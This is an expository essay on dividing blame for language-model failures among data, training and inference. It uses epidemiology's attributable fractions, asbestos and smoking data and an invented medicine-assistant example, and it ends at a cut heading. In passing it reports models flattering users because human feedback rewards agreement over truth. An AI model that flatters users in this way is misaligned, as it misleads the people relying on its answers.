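# Can blame for a model failure be divided among data, training and inference?

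## The three stages and what it means to blame one

A large language model is a computer program that writes text piece by piece, at each step choosing a likely continuation of the text so far. Its behavior depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which developers set by training it on examples. Sometimes the output has a flaw that nobody intended, such as a made-up reference or a stereotype. People then tend to blame the data the model learned from, the training procedure, or the way somebody ran the finished model, and occasionally they assign a percentage of the blame.

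The three stages of making and running a model are data, training and inference. Blaming a stage for a failure usually means saying that it helped cause the failure, rather than assigning moral or legal responsibility. Even this causal claim is harder to interpret than it looks, because the stages affect one another. Epidemiologists have long had the same problem with diseases that require several causes at once, where the shares attributed to each cause can add up to more than 100%.

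### How a language model is made and run

Developers begin with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict each token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text from the tokens before it. After each batch of predictions, an optimization procedure adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct tokens more probable. The model picks up grammar, facts and some ability to reason, but it remains what *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) calls a completion machine, and it may well continue a question with another question.

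Post-training turns this base model into an assistant. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on the same next-token prediction task, using pairs of instructions and good responses. Reinforcement learning from human feedback often follows. People rank alternative answers, a second model (the preference model) learns to predict their rankings, and training then pushes the language model towards answers that the preference model scores highly. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) explains two common alternatives that don't use a preference model. Direct preference optimization trains the language model directly on pairs of a chosen and a rejected answer. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards still scores answers, but uses a fixed rule, such as checking whether the answer to a math problem is right.

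Real pipelines have more phases than this. The Allen Institute for AI trained the base version of Olmo 3, a family of open models, in three phases that the technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025), treats separately: pretraining, "midtraining" and an extension to longer texts. According to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), supervised fine-tuning on examples of step-by-step thinking comes next. One version then gets further fine-tuning on instructions before preference optimization and reinforcement learning, while another, meant for long reasoning, skips the instruction phase.

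At inference the weights no longer change. Somebody supplies a prompt, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, a sampling rule picks one, and the cycle repeats with that token added. The best-known setting of the sampling rule is the temperature, T, which raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. If the right token has probability 0.9 and a wrong one 0.1, a temperature of 2 raises the wrong token's probability to 0.25, and a temperature of 0.5 lowers it to about 0.01. Inference also includes serving, the hardware and software that deliver the answers. To save memory, operators may store the weights less precisely (quantization) or set many of them to zero (pruning).

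### Where the three-way list comes from

Researchers sorted failures by the stages of a system's life cycle before today's chatbots existed. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019) traced the harms of machine learning to data collection, model development and deployment. The best-known version for language models is the survey of hallucination by Huang and colleagues. Hallucination is output that sounds plausible but contradicts the facts, cannot be verified, or departs from what the user supplied.

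The data category covers misinformation that the model repeats, such as the claim that Thomas Edison invented the light bulb, facts too rare or recent for the model to have learned, and poor post-training examples. Training covers weaknesses of next-token prediction, fine-tuning that trains the model to answer every question, and human feedback that rewards agreement over truth. Inference covers random sampling, excessive attention to nearby words, a mathematical limit on the probabilities the output layer can express, and failures to combine known facts.

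Models have difficulty learning new facts from fine-tuning examples, and the more of them they do learn, the more they hallucinate. Huang and colleagues list this finding under both data, because the examples contain facts that pretraining did not supply, and training, because the procedure forces the model to fit answers beyond its knowledge. Other problems in the survey look just as easy to move to another stage. Huang and colleagues put "exposure bias" under training, but it is a mismatch between training, where the model continues correct text, and inference, where it continues its own output, including any errors. They put the "Reversal Curse", in which a model that has learned "A is B" cannot answer the question the other way round, under inference, although changing the sampling rule would not obviously fix it.

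*Hallucinations in LLMs*, a later survey by Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), uses the same three headings and is more open about their status. It describes the scheme as "an analytical abstraction", allows the categories to overlap, and concludes that hallucinations rarely come from one isolated mechanism. Its summary table pairs each root cause with a trigger. For biased training data, the trigger is an ambiguous or culturally sensitive prompt. On this account, the flaw in the data causes a failure only when a certain kind of input arrives at inference, so one could file the failure under data or inference. Neither survey measures how much each stage contributes. Both sort published findings, and Lamba and colleagues acknowledge that the sorting takes interpretive judgment.

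Post-training data blurs the borders between stages further, because some of it comes from models. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* reports that the developers of Olmo 3 used about 4.9 million GPU-hours on one supercomputer to generate synthetic data. Part of that work filtered the prompts for reinforcement learning, removing those that the model already solved too often to learn from, so the model's own ability helped determine what it would learn next. Interconnects' newsletter post *Olmo 3* also describes two of the post-training recipes as distilled from a range of open and closed language models, meaning that Olmo learned from their outputs. A quirk that another company trained into its model could therefore reach Olmo 3 as data.

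Reinforcement learning joins all three stages in a single loop. A generator runs the current model to produce answers, and a trainer uses the scored answers to update the weights. If the model learns from a bad answer that received a high score, inference produced the answer, the answer served as data, and the scoring rule is part of training. One workable convention counts every example the model learns from as data, whatever its source, and counts the objective, the scoring rule and the optimization procedure as training. Other conventions would also work, but blaming "the data" means little unless it is clear which convention is being used.

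### The "data problem" dispute

Researchers publicly argued over much of this in 2020, about images rather than text. That June, a demonstration of PULSE, a Duke University system that generates a sharp face from a blurred one, turned a pixelated photograph of Barack Obama into an image of a white man. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, wrote on Twitter that "ML systems are biased when data is biased". He said the network had learned mainly from pictures of white people, and that the exact same system trained on a dataset from Senegal would make everyone look African. The Gradient, an online magazine, collected the exchange that followed.

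Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's work on AI ethics, replied that one cannot reduce the harms to dataset bias. El Mahdi El Mhamdi countered with a thought experiment in which the data stays fixed and covers the whole American population. A system that minimizes average error would make almost everyone look white, he suggested, while one that minimizes median error might make more people look black. Maxim Raginsky objected that researchers normally describe learning as an interaction of architecture, data, algorithm and loss function, and should not drop that view when the subject is bias. LeCun answered that he had never meant data was the only cause. According to VentureBeat's report that week, his claim was about PULSE in particular, though he also maintained that data was the primary source of bias in modern systems generally.

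LeCun's prediction and El Mhamdi's can both be true. LeCun's changes the data and keeps the algorithm fixed, while El Mhamdi's does the reverse. Neither man's tweet reported an experiment, and even if experiments had confirmed both predictions, they would not have shown which cause was primary. That would have required a common measure for comparing a change of dataset with a change of loss function, and nobody in the exchange proposed one.

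The next year, Sara Hooker, a researcher at Google, took up the argument in *Moving Beyond "Algorithmic Bias is a Data Problem"* (2021), which disputes the belief that a model merely reflects the bias in its dataset. Hooker argued that model design choices can amplify a skew in the data, so changing the design can reduce the harm, often with less labor than collecting comprehensive new data.

Some of the evidence came from an earlier experiment on pruning. In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) trained networks to tell whether a celebrity in a photograph was blond. Blond men made up 0.85% of the training pictures and blond women 14%. Removing 95% of the weights lowered overall accuracy only slightly, from 94.73% to 93.39%. But the rate at which the network wrongly labeled people blond rose by 49.54% for men and 6.32% for women, relative to the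 rates before pruning.

The men's rate, however, began at 0.93%, so it rose by only about half a percentage point. For the opposite mistake, failing to identify someone who was blond, the relative increase was much larger for women. The experiment shows that pruning spreads new errors unevenly across the groups. The authors interpret this as pruning sacrificing rare cases, but the experiment doesn't establish that. It also doesn't test whether pruning amplifies the skew in the data, because that would require comparing these results with pruned and unpruned networks trained on balanced data.

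Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias*, found a similar and equally uneven effect in language models. They gave three models questions to which the only justified answer was "unknown". In one of them, Mistral-7B, one method of removing half the weights raised the share of stereotyped answers from 28.2% to 51.9%, although perplexity, a standard measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose by just 3.5%. The same treatment left the other two models' shares almost unchanged, and the share rose in all three only when 70% of the weights were removed. Much the same operation also belongs to training in one study and to inference in the other, because Hooker and colleagues pruned their networks during training, whereas Rath and Maliakkal pruned finished models in preparation for deployment.

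### Four questions behind one word

Much of the disagreement over PULSE came from people answering different questions. Someone who asks which stage is to blame for a failure may want to know where the behavior first appeared, what would have prevented it, what is easiest to change, or who is accountable, and these questions often have different answers.

Testers can find the stage at which a behavior first appears if the developers kept a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, after each stage. They can then run the same prompts through the checkpoints in order. *Represented but misread* (2026) could track changes this way for three base models whose developers had released such checkpoints. But a behavior may appear long after its cause. A base model only continues text, so there are few chances to notice whether it flatters the person asking. Flattery that first appears after supervised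 fine-tuning might therefore still be due in good part to the pretraining text. The Olmo 3 release includes a line of models that goes from the base model straight to reinforcement learning, without supervised fine-tuning. Researchers can compare these models with ones that had supervised fine-tuning, which is more useful for finding a cause than testing checkpoints in order.

Prevention is the strictly causal question. In *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026) ask how the model's behavior would have changed if the updates from one part of its development had not occurred. They define the effect of that part as the final model's performance minus the performance of a second model, which goes through the same development with those updates skipped. They score blocks of weight updates, which can range from a whole stage such as fine-tuning down to a single update, and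 they note that the choice of block size changes what the scores mean. Each update reflects both the examples in a batch and the optimizer's settings, so a large score for a block doesn't show whether the data or the training procedure was at fault.

The easiest repair may be at yet another stage. LeCun recommended dealing with skewed data by equalizing how often each category comes up during training, and another researcher, Alex Rubinsteyn, replied that this was itself an algorithmic choice. The difficulty of repair was also central to Hooker's case. In the opening of the essay, which Machine Learning Times (2021) reprinted, Hooker points out that reweighting the data requires knowing beforehand which sensitive features cause the bias and having labels for them. With language models, the easiest repair is often to add a line to the prompt. If the line works, its absence was a cause in the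 preventive sense, even though the behavior may have come from pretraining text that is now impractical to replace.

The question of who is answerable for a failure is about people. The computer scientist Charles Isbell complained that LeCun's framing moves responsibility away from an algorithm's designer. One can accept that complaint without disputing what LeCun said about the dataset, since designers choose their datasets. Zhang and colleagues conflate causation with answerability when they call their causal effect "accountability". A score attached to a block of updates does not identify who approved it, what they could have foreseen, or what duty they had to check. The paper more modestly advises treating a high score as a reason to inspect that part of development.

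### Why a contrast is needed

No language model works without pretraining, so pretraining caused every failure of every language model, in the sense that none of them would have happened without it. It also caused every success. This is true but useless until the speaker specifies the contrast, which is what would have taken pretraining's place. The contrast might be the same text without a suspect set of documents, or the same text in a different order.

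Zhang and colleagues' definition compares making a stage's updates with skipping them. This makes sense for a late round of fine-tuning, because a usable model existed beforehand. But skipping pretraining would mean fine-tuning a network with random weights. Their main language experiment avoids the problem by starting from a model that Google had already pretrained and skipping only parts of the fine-tuning.

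Likewise, a claim that temperature caused an error is incomplete unless it states which other temperature it is compared with and on which set of prompts. Huang and colleagues name high temperature as a cause of hallucination, because it gives improbable tokens a better chance. Lamba and colleagues name low temperature, because it commits the model to its most probable token even when that token is wrong and later tokens build on the mistake. Both may be right, because they may compare different temperatures on different questions. Randomness can only hurt if the model's most probable answer is correct, but it sometimes avoids that answer when it is wrong.

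### An example with eight failure rates

An invented case makes it possible to state all the contrasts at once. An assistant answers a fixed set of questions about medicines, and it fails when it cites a study that does not exist. Its failure rate is the proportion of answers in which that happens. Each stage has one flaw and one repair:

- Data: the fine-tuning examples cite many obscure studies that the pretraining text never mentioned. The repair removes those examples.
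- Training: the scoring rule gives no credit for admitting ignorance. The repair gives some.
- Inference: the operator samples at a high temperature. The repair lowers it.

A three-digit code gives the states of data, training and inference, in that order, with 1 for flawed and 0 for repaired. The code therefore describes eight possible systems.

| Code | Data | Training | Inference | Failure rate |
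|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | repaired | repaired | repaired | 2% |
| 100 | flawed | repaired | repaired | 4% |
| 010 | repaired | flawed | repaired | 4% |
| 001 | repaired | repaired | flawed | 2% |
| 110 | flawed | flawed | repaired | 20% |
| 101 | flawed | repaired | flawed | 6% |
| 011 | repaired | flawed | flawed | 6% |
| 111 | flawed | flawed | flawed | 40% |

The system that people used is 111. The rate for 000 is above zero because repairing these flaws may not remove every cause of failure. Theory also gives reasons to expect some failures to remain. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, prove that for any computable language model, however developers train or prompt it, there is some set of correct answers that it cannot fully reproduce. They construct those answers to disagree with the model, so the proof implies no particular rate on questions about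 medicines. They also cite a result by Kalai and Vempala that is closer to practice, a lower bound on the hallucination rate of models whose probabilities are well calibrated, which holds even when the training data is perfect.

The effect of a repair depends on which other flaws are present. Repairing the data while leaving the other two flaws in place (111 to 011) lowers the failure rate from 40% to 6%, while the same repair in an otherwise sound system (100 to 000) lowers it from 4% to 2%. Raising the temperature has no effect on the failure rate when data and training are both repaired (000 and 001), but doubles it when both are flawed (110 and 111). A developer can't learn any of this from the 111 row alone, which is all they have when an incident comes to light.

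## Why the fractions due to interacting causes do not add up to 100%

If the developer had all eight rates, they could try to divide the blame by working out the proportion of failures that each repair would have prevented. Epidemiologists have calculated such proportions for diseases since the 1950s and call them attributable fractions. When causes interact, their attributable fractions often add up to well over 100%, even if every calculation is correct.

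### Levin's formula

Columbia University's *Adjusted Attributable Fractions*, an online guide to the method, traces the measure to a 1953 paper on lung cancer by Morton Levin. Levin compared the disease rate in a whole population with the rate that would prevail if nobody had the exposure in question, such as smoking. The attributable fraction is the difference between the two rates, divided by the rate in the whole population. Let p be the proportion of people who have the exposure, and let RR, the relative risk, be the rate among people with the exposure divided by the rate among people without it. Then:

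attributable fraction = p(RR − 1) / [1 + p(RR − 1)]

Counting cases makes the formula easier to follow. Hanley's *A heuristic approach to the formulas for population attributable fraction* uses an example in which two-fifths of a population have an exposure that raises the rate of a disease from 1.0 to 1.5 cases per 10,000 people. Without the exposure, a million people would have 100 cases. The exposure adds half a case per 10,000 among the 400,000 exposed people, which makes 20 more cases. So 20 of the 120 cases, or one-sixth, are attributable to the exposure. The formula gives the same answer, since 0.4 × 0.5 is 0.2, and 0.2 divided by 1.2 is one-sixth.

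The fraction depends on how common the exposure is and how much it raises the risk. If everyone were exposed, p would be 1 and the formula would simplify to (RR − 1)/RR, which here is one-third. This simpler formula suits a flaw in a model's data or training, because every answer comes from the same weights and is therefore exposed to the flaw.

Inference settings, however, can differ between requests. In the invented example about medicines, the high temperature doubles the failure rate from 20% to 40% when the other two flaws are present. If the operator always uses the high temperature, half the failures are attributable to it. If the operator uses it for only 30% of requests, the overall failure rate is 26% and the attributable fraction is only 23%, although the high temperature still doubles the failure rate on the requests that use it.

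### Sufficient causes

The usual explanation for totals above 100% uses a model of causes that the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman published in 1976. In *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, Rothman and Greenland (2005) define a sufficient cause as a complete causal mechanism, a set of conditions that together make the disease inevitable. They call these conditions component causes, and the mechanism would not work if any one of them were missing.

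In one example, a person whose balance has been poor since a head injury slips years later on an icy path and breaks a hip. The fall may have required the old injury, the ice, the lack of a handrail and the wrong shoes. If so, removing any one of them would have prevented it. A count of the broken hips that a handrail would have prevented should include this one, and so should a count of those that clearing the ice would have prevented. Both counts are correct, but adding them counts this hip twice.

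A disease can have several sufficient causes, and a component that belongs to all of them has an attributable fraction of 100%. Rothman and Greenland give the example of yellow shanks, a trait that appears only in fowl that have certain genes and eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains will see the trait in only one and think it is genetic. Another farmer, who keeps only that strain and feeds some birds yellow corn and others white, will blame the diet. Genes and diet each account for 100% of the cases, and Rothman and Greenland see no reasonable way to divide the cases between them.

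An assistant may likewise cite a made-up study in an answer about medicines only because its data, training and inference were all flawed. If fixing any one of these flaws would have produced a sound answer, the failure is fully attributable to each of them.

Rothman's model is deterministic, but it can apply to a program that picks tokens at random if we treat the random numbers behind a particular answer as another component cause. The same weights, prompt and random numbers should in principle produce the same text.

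The model also explains why a cause's apparent strength can vary so much. A component does harm only where the rest of its set is present, so its measured effect depends on how common the other components are. This is why the high temperature in the eight-rate table does harm only alongside another flaw, even though the sampling rule is the same in every case.

### Asbestos and smoking

Lung cancer among asbestos workers is a standard real example. Hammond, Selikoff and Seidman published a large study of American insulation workers in 1979, and a Virginia Commonwealth University teaching page, *Age Standardized Lung Cancer Death Rates for Cigarette Smoking and/or Occupational Exposure*, reproduces its death rates.

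| Worked with asbestos | Smoked | Lung cancer deaths per 100,000 man-years |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | 11 |
| yes | no | 58 |
| no | yes | 123 |
| yes | yes | 602 |

We assume that the groups differ in no other way that matters. If the smoking asbestos workers had never smoked, their rate would have been 58 instead of 602, so removing smoking would have prevented 90% of their deaths. If they had smoked but never worked with asbestos, the rate would have been 123, so removing asbestos would have prevented 80%. The two fractions total 170%. Removing both exposures would have reduced the rate to 11, preventing 98% of the deaths.

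*Asbestos, Smoking and Lung Cancer* (Klebe, Leigh and colleagues, 2019) divides the same risk into parts. If the risk for people with neither exposure is set at 1, the risk for people with both is about 53. Of that 53, the baseline contributes 1, smoking on its own 10, and asbestos on its own 4. The remaining 38 appears only when the two occur together. Removing smoking eliminates the 10 and the 38, and removing asbestos eliminates the 4 and the 38, so the 38 is counted in both fractions. Klebe and colleagues consider it impossible to divide this joint part between the two causes.

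The figures are less precise than they look. The study covered 276 lung cancer deaths among the insulation workers, but a table in Muscat and colleagues (1995) lists only four among men who had never smoked. Chance could easily have made that number two or eight. Treating the four deaths as a random count gives a plausible range of roughly 16 to 150 for the rate of 58. Across that range, removing smoking would prevent between 75% and 97% of the deaths among workers with both exposures, and the total for the two causes would exceed 100%.

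The overlap was smaller in a later study of North American insulators by Markowitz and colleagues, which Klebe and colleagues also describe. Among men without asbestosis, which is scarring of the lungs by asbestos, the risk relative to people with neither exposure was 3.6 for asbestos alone, 10.3 for smoking alone and 14.4 for both. By the same calculation, removing smoking would prevent 75% of the deaths among men with both exposures, and removing asbestos would prevent 28%. These percentages add up to just over 100% because the combined effect of the two exposures in this group was only slightly more than additive.

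### Interaction depends on the scale

Asbestos and smoking interact strongly in the 1979 rates if one measures effects as differences. Asbestos adds 47 deaths per 100,000 man-years among non-smokers and 479 among smokers. If the effects added, people with both exposures would have a rate of about 170, but the actual rate is 432 higher.

With ratios the interaction nearly vanishes. Asbestos multiplies the death rate by 5.3 among non-smokers and by 4.9 among smokers. If the effects simply multiplied, the rate with both exposures would be about 650, not far from the observed 602. So it is possible to say that smoking makes asbestos ten times as dangerous, or that smoking makes almost no difference to how dangerous asbestos is, and to support both statements with the same four numbers. (The second statement depends heavily on the four deaths among non-smokers.)

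Published results can seem to conflict because whether two causes interact depends on the scale used. For a group of British asbestos workers, *Absence of multiplicative interactions between occupational lung carcinogens and tobacco smoking* reports an interaction between asbestos and smoking on the additive scale but none on the multiplicative scale, as expected if the two risks roughly multiply.

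The size of the joint effect is also disputed. *Additive Synergism between Asbestos and Smoking in Lung Cancer Risk*, a meta-analysis of 17 studies, found that the joint effect was greater than the sum of the separate effects. In the studies that compared patients with controls, the joint risk was 0.91 times what multiplying the effects would predict, which is consistent with a multiplicative effect. In the studies that followed workers over time, it was about half the predicted risk. Klebe and colleagues think multiplication fits the evidence best overall.

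Whether attributable fractions add up depends on interaction measured on the difference scale. When two causes are both present, the sum of the fractions for removing each one, minus the fraction for removing both, equals the interaction on this scale divided by the rate when both are present. In the asbestos case this is 432 divided by 602, or 72%, the gap between 170% and 98%. Two harmful causes whose effects multiply perfectly therefore always have overlapping fractions, even though a researcher working with ratios would report no interaction between them.

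Differences also matter more for deciding what to do. Pearce and Greenland (2023), in *On causal and preventive interdependence*, review a long debate among epidemiologists over the meaning of interaction. They report that participants preferred the additive scale for public health decisions, provided the costs of a decision correspond to the number of cases it produces or prevents. Keeping asbestos away from 100,000 smokers for a year would prevent about ten times as many deaths as keeping it away from 100,000 non-smokers.

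### The eight failure rates

The same method works with three causes. The flawed system, 111, fails in 40% of its answers. Repairing the data alone lowers the failure rate to 6%, which prevents 85% of the failures. Repairing the training alone also prevents 85%, and lowering the temperature alone prevents 50% by halving the rate to 20%. The three fractions add up to 220%. Repairing all three stages together lowers the rate to 2%, which prevents 95% of the failures.

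Rothman's model can be used to trace where the excess over 100% comes from. If the flawed system gives 1,000 answers, 400 fail. Repairing everything would still leave 20 failures. If only the data were flawed, 40 would fail, so another 20 require only the data flaw. Likewise, 20 require only the training flaw. With both flaws and a low temperature, 200 would fail, and subtracting the 60 already explained leaves 140 that require both flaws. The rest can be calculated from the other rows of the eight-rate table.

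| Flaws that the failure needs | Failures per 1,000 answers | Single repairs that would prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| none of the three | 20 | 0 |
| data only | 20 | 1 |
| training only | 20 | 1 |
| data and training | 140 | 2 |
| data and inference | 20 | 2 |
| training and inference | 20 | 2 |
| all three | 160 | 3 |

The three attributable fractions add up to 220% because their sum counts 40 failures once, 180 twice and 160 three times, which makes 880 counts for 400 failures. Only 40 of the 400 failures are attributable to a single stage, so it would be false to say of this system that "most of these failures were data problems and not training problems", even though repairing the data would prevent most of them.

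This breakdown assumes that no flaw ever prevents a failure that would otherwise have happened, and that no failure has two separate routes, each enough to produce it. We can't confirm these assumptions from the rates.

Pearce and Greenland show why separate routes matter with an imaginary group of two people. One falls ill if exposed to either of two causes, and the other falls ill only if exposed to both. Both people have both exposures and are ill. Removing either cause alone would prevent only the second person's illness, so each cause has an attributable fraction of 50%. These fractions add up to 100%, and removing both causes would prevent both cases, but neither case can be attributed to just one cause.

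Totals can fall below 100% for the same reason. If both people were like the first, removing either cause alone would prevent nothing, and both fractions would be 0%. Something similar could happen if a false claim about a medicine appeared in both the pretraining text and the fine-tuning examples, and either was enough to teach it to the model. A developer who removed one source at a time would conclude that neither mattered.

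### Forcing the causes to total 100%

The fractions of cancer due to different causes can add up to more than 100%, because a cancer due to smoking can also be due to asbestos. Rothman and Greenland conclude that the sum has no upper limit. They describe an unpublished paper from the 1970s in which scientists at the US National Institutes of Health proposed that as much as 40% of cancer was due to exposures at work. Critics replied that smoking, diet, alcohol and other causes already accounted for so much that far less than 40% was left over. The 40% may have been too high, but this argument doesn't show it, because it assumes the fractions can't total more than 100%.

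Rowe, Powell and Flanders discussed this in their 2004 paper, *Why population-attributable fractions can sum to more than one*. Columbia University's guide cites them among those who accept totals above 100% because several risk factors can contribute to the same disease. Our World in Data's *Why isn’t it possible to sum up the death toll* (2023) draws on their paper to warn against subtraction: if one factor accounts for 50% of deaths and another for 30%, it doesn't follow that unknown factors cause the remaining 20%. Data accounts for 85% of the medicine assistant's failures, but it would be the same mistake to conclude that training can account for at most 15%, because training also accounts for 85%.

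In *Health Equity and the Fallacy of Treating Causes of Population Health* (2017), Nancy Krieger found that well-known researchers had encouraged the mistake of treating the fractions as parts of 100%, even while warning against it. In 1981 Richard Doll and Richard Peto published a table of the causes of cancer deaths in the United States, which attributed 30% to tobacco, 35% to diet and smaller percentages to other factors. They knew that the causes could overlap and wrote that they hoped nobody would add the figures together. But their best estimates added up to 97%, and many people read the table as a complete account. When Peto published a revised version in 1985, he kept almost the same figures but added a line giving the total as "200 or more".

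Krieger also criticizes County Health Rankings, an American project that compares the health of local areas. Its model gives 40% to social and economic factors, 30% to health behaviors, 20% to clinical care and 10% to the physical environment. Making the weights total 100% would be a reasonable convenience if the project used them only as a convention for calculating a single index. But it justified them partly by how much of the variation in health each group of factors explained, and it intends the rankings to guide where money goes.

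The fractions due to multiple causes can total more or less than 100%, so Krieger goes too far in saying that they must exceed it. Causes that simply add don't overlap, which means their fractions don't total more than 100%. When each cause can produce the outcome alone, the fractions can total less than 100%. Rules such as the Shapley value make the shares add up by adopting a convention for dividing the part of the effect that the causes produce together.

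### Shares of variance

Researchers often divide up the variation in an outcome instead of the outcome itself. For example, they ask how much of the variation in height across a population is due to genetic differences, rather than how much of one person's height is due to genes. The shares due to each cause, together with those for interaction and unexplained variation, do add up to 100%. But the geneticist Richard Lewontin argued in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974, reprinted in 2006) that finding how much each cause contributes to the variation is a different question from finding how much it contributes to the outcome.

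Lewontin began with two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can measure each man's contribution by counting his bricks. If one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks would be absurd. Lewontin thought that genes and environment are like the mortar and the bricks, and that analyzing a trait's variance instead of the trait itself does not change that. It only replaces the trait with deviations from the population's average, which depend on which genes and environments are common in that population.

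Suppose a company runs many medicine assistants, all at the high temperature in the eight-rate table. Half have flawed data and 90% have flawed training, with the two flaws occurring independently. As before, the failure rate is 2% with neither flaw, 6% with either flaw alone and 40% with both. A standard analysis of variance would attribute 82% of the variance in failure rates to data, 11% to training and 7% to their interaction. If instead 90% had flawed data and half had flawed training, the shares for data and training would swap. Yet the two flaws affect the failure rates symmetrically, and each repair changes the failure rate of a given kind of assistant by the same amount in both cases.

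A flaw that every assistant shares explains none of the variance among assistants, however many failures it causes. Krieger quotes a parable that Lancelot Hogben, a biologist and statistician, published in 1933. In a besieged city, a million children are stunted because their food lacks vitamins, while a biochemist's four children, who have a private supply, grow normally. Ending the siege would help nearly every child in the city, but statisticians conclude that it would do little good because they find that differences in diet account for far less than 1% of the variance in body weight.

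The variance due to a cause also isn't the amount by which the total variance would fall if that cause stopped varying. Lewontin showed that the total could even rise, as it can for the assistants. If half have flawed data and half have flawed training, independently of each other, the standard deviation of their failure rates is about 15 percentage points. If all of them instead have the flawed scoring rule, training no longer varies. Half then fail 6% of the time and half 40%, and the standard deviation rises to 17 points.

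Lewontin allowed an exception for cases where the effects of genes and environment add. A difference in genes then has the same effect in every environment, and an analysis of variance can recover that effect. Even then, each cause's share of the variance depends on how much each cause varies in the population. Lewontin also objected to assuming additivity just because an analysis found little interaction, since there may be little interaction across a narrow range of environments but a lot across a wider one.

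A more recent dispute involved the same confusion. In 2015 Cristian Tomasetti and Bert Vogelstein reported in *Science* that tissues whose stem cells divide more often have higher rates of cancer. The correlation was 0.81, so the number of divisions explained about 65% of the variation between tissues. They concluded that most of this variation was due to "bad luck", meaning random mutations during cell division. In the public debate, this became a claim that chance causes two-thirds of cancers.

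Krieger reproduces a reply by Clarice Weinberg and Dmitri Zaykin, who imagined exposing the whole country to a chemical that doubled the rate of every cancer. Half of all cases would then be due to the chemical, but the correlation would not change, and the analysis would still attribute two-thirds to cell division. A comparison of many language models would have the same limitation. If they were all trained on the same flawed web pages, the differences between their failure rates would not show how many failures those pages caused.

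### Predicting the result of one repair

An attributable fraction is still useful for predicting the effect of a single change. If the eight rates are right, a developer who repairs only the data can expect 85% fewer failures, even though repairing only the training would reduce them by the same amount.

The prediction holds only under certain conditions. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* (Levine, 2006) lists three from a standard reference work: the estimate must be unbiased, the exposure must cause the disease, and removing it must leave the other risk factors unchanged. Levine adds that a specific intervention must exist that would produce the assumed fall in risk. Levine's main example is deaths due to obesity. Persuading people to eat better and exercise would affect the death rate differently from removing the same amount of fat by liposuction, so a fraction for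 obesity in general does not predict the result of either.

The 90% figure for asbestos workers compares smokers with people who never smoked, but a smoker's risk doesn't fall to that of a never-smoker immediately after quitting. In the study by Markowitz and colleagues, lung cancer deaths among insulators halved within ten years of quitting and took about 30 years to approach the level of those who had never smoked. The 90% figure would therefore greatly overstate the benefit of a campaign to help current workers quit, at least at first.

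"Repairing the data" is similarly vague. A developer could remove the fine-tuning examples that cite obscure studies, or keep them and add the studies to the pretraining text, and the two repairs might produce quite different failure rates. Removing the examples also leaves less fine-tuning data, and any later reinforcement learning will start from a different model. The 85% applies to one particular repair, tested on one set of questions, with the rest of development either unchanged or changing as it did in the test.

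Defining a cause more broadly can increase the fraction attributed to it without making that fraction more useful. Levine notes that one could attribute 100% of breast cancer to being over 15. Similarly, the more broadly suspect data is defined, the closer its fraction is likely to get to 100%.

The fractions apply only to the first repair. After the developer repairs the data, the failure rate is 6%. Repairing the training then prevents 67% of the remaining failures rather than 85%, and lowering the temperature prevents 33% rather than 50%. The developer could not have predicted either figure by testing each repair separately on the original system, because both depend on the failure rates of systems with two repairs.

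## Rules for dividing a joint effect into shares

If the shares have to add up, somebody must decide how to count the failures that several causes produce together. One option is to repair the causes one after another and credit each repair with the failures it prevents. Another is to average those credits over every possible order of repair. A third is to leave the joint part undivided and report it separately.

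Repairing all three stages of the medicine assistant lowers its failure rate from 40% to 2%, so there are 38 percentage points to divide. Repairing the data first removes 34 of them, so the data's share is 34 out of 38, or 89%. This is slightly more than its attributable fraction, which is 34 out of 40, or 85%.

### Repairing one cause after another

Geir Egil Eide and Olaf Gefeller proposed sequential attributable fractions in 1995. Their method credits the first cause removed with its ordinary attributable fraction, and each later cause with only the further reduction that its removal brings. Each step starts where the previous one ended, so the credits add up to the joint effect whatever the order. But the individual credits depend heavily on the order, as the medicine assistant example shows.

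| Order of repair | Points credited to data | Points credited to training | Points credited to inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| data, training, inference | 34 | 4 | 0 |
| data, inference, training | 34 | 2 | 2 |
| training, data, inference | 4 | 34 | 0 |
| training, inference, data | 2 | 34 | 2 |
| inference, data, training | 16 | 2 | 20 |
| inference, training, data | 2 | 16 | 20 |
| average | 15.3 | 15.3 | 7.3 |

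Data accounts for 89% of the 38 points if the developer repairs it first and 5% if the developer repairs it last. The share for inference ranges from 0% to 53%.

The order in which causes are removed can also change their shares in real data. *Biostatistics and epidemiology* (Benichou, 2007) uses a French study of oesophageal cancer with 200 patients and 775 controls. Heavier drinking and heavier smoking together account for 86.2% of the cases. Removing drinking first attributes 70.9% to drinking and the remaining 15.3% to smoking. Removing smoking first attributes 32.4% to smoking and the remaining 53.8% to drinking. Drinking has the larger share in both orders, but the gap falls from 56 percentage points to 21.

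Sometimes the causes would be removed in a known order, and the shares can follow it. Benichou considers sequential fractions meaningful for prevention programs that tackle one exposure after another. Ferguson, Alvarez-Iglesias and colleagues (2016), in *Estimating average attributable fractions with confidence intervals*, go further and say that if only one order of removal were possible, that order would give the correct partition. A developer might be able to lower the temperature today, change the scoring rule in the next round of training and replace the examples only after that. The shares would then be 53% for inference, 42% for training and 5% for data. These shares depend on that developer's plan, however. Another developer with the same flawed system and a clean dataset ready to use could replace the examples first, and would then attribute 89% to data.

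Eide and Gefeller suggested starting with the cause with the largest individual fraction. In their example of chronic cough, smoking comes first with 41.2%, and exposure to dust at work adds 10.0%. This advice doesn't settle the medicine case, because data and training tie at 34 points. Whichever the developer picks first gets 89%, and the other gets at most 11%.

### Averaging over every order

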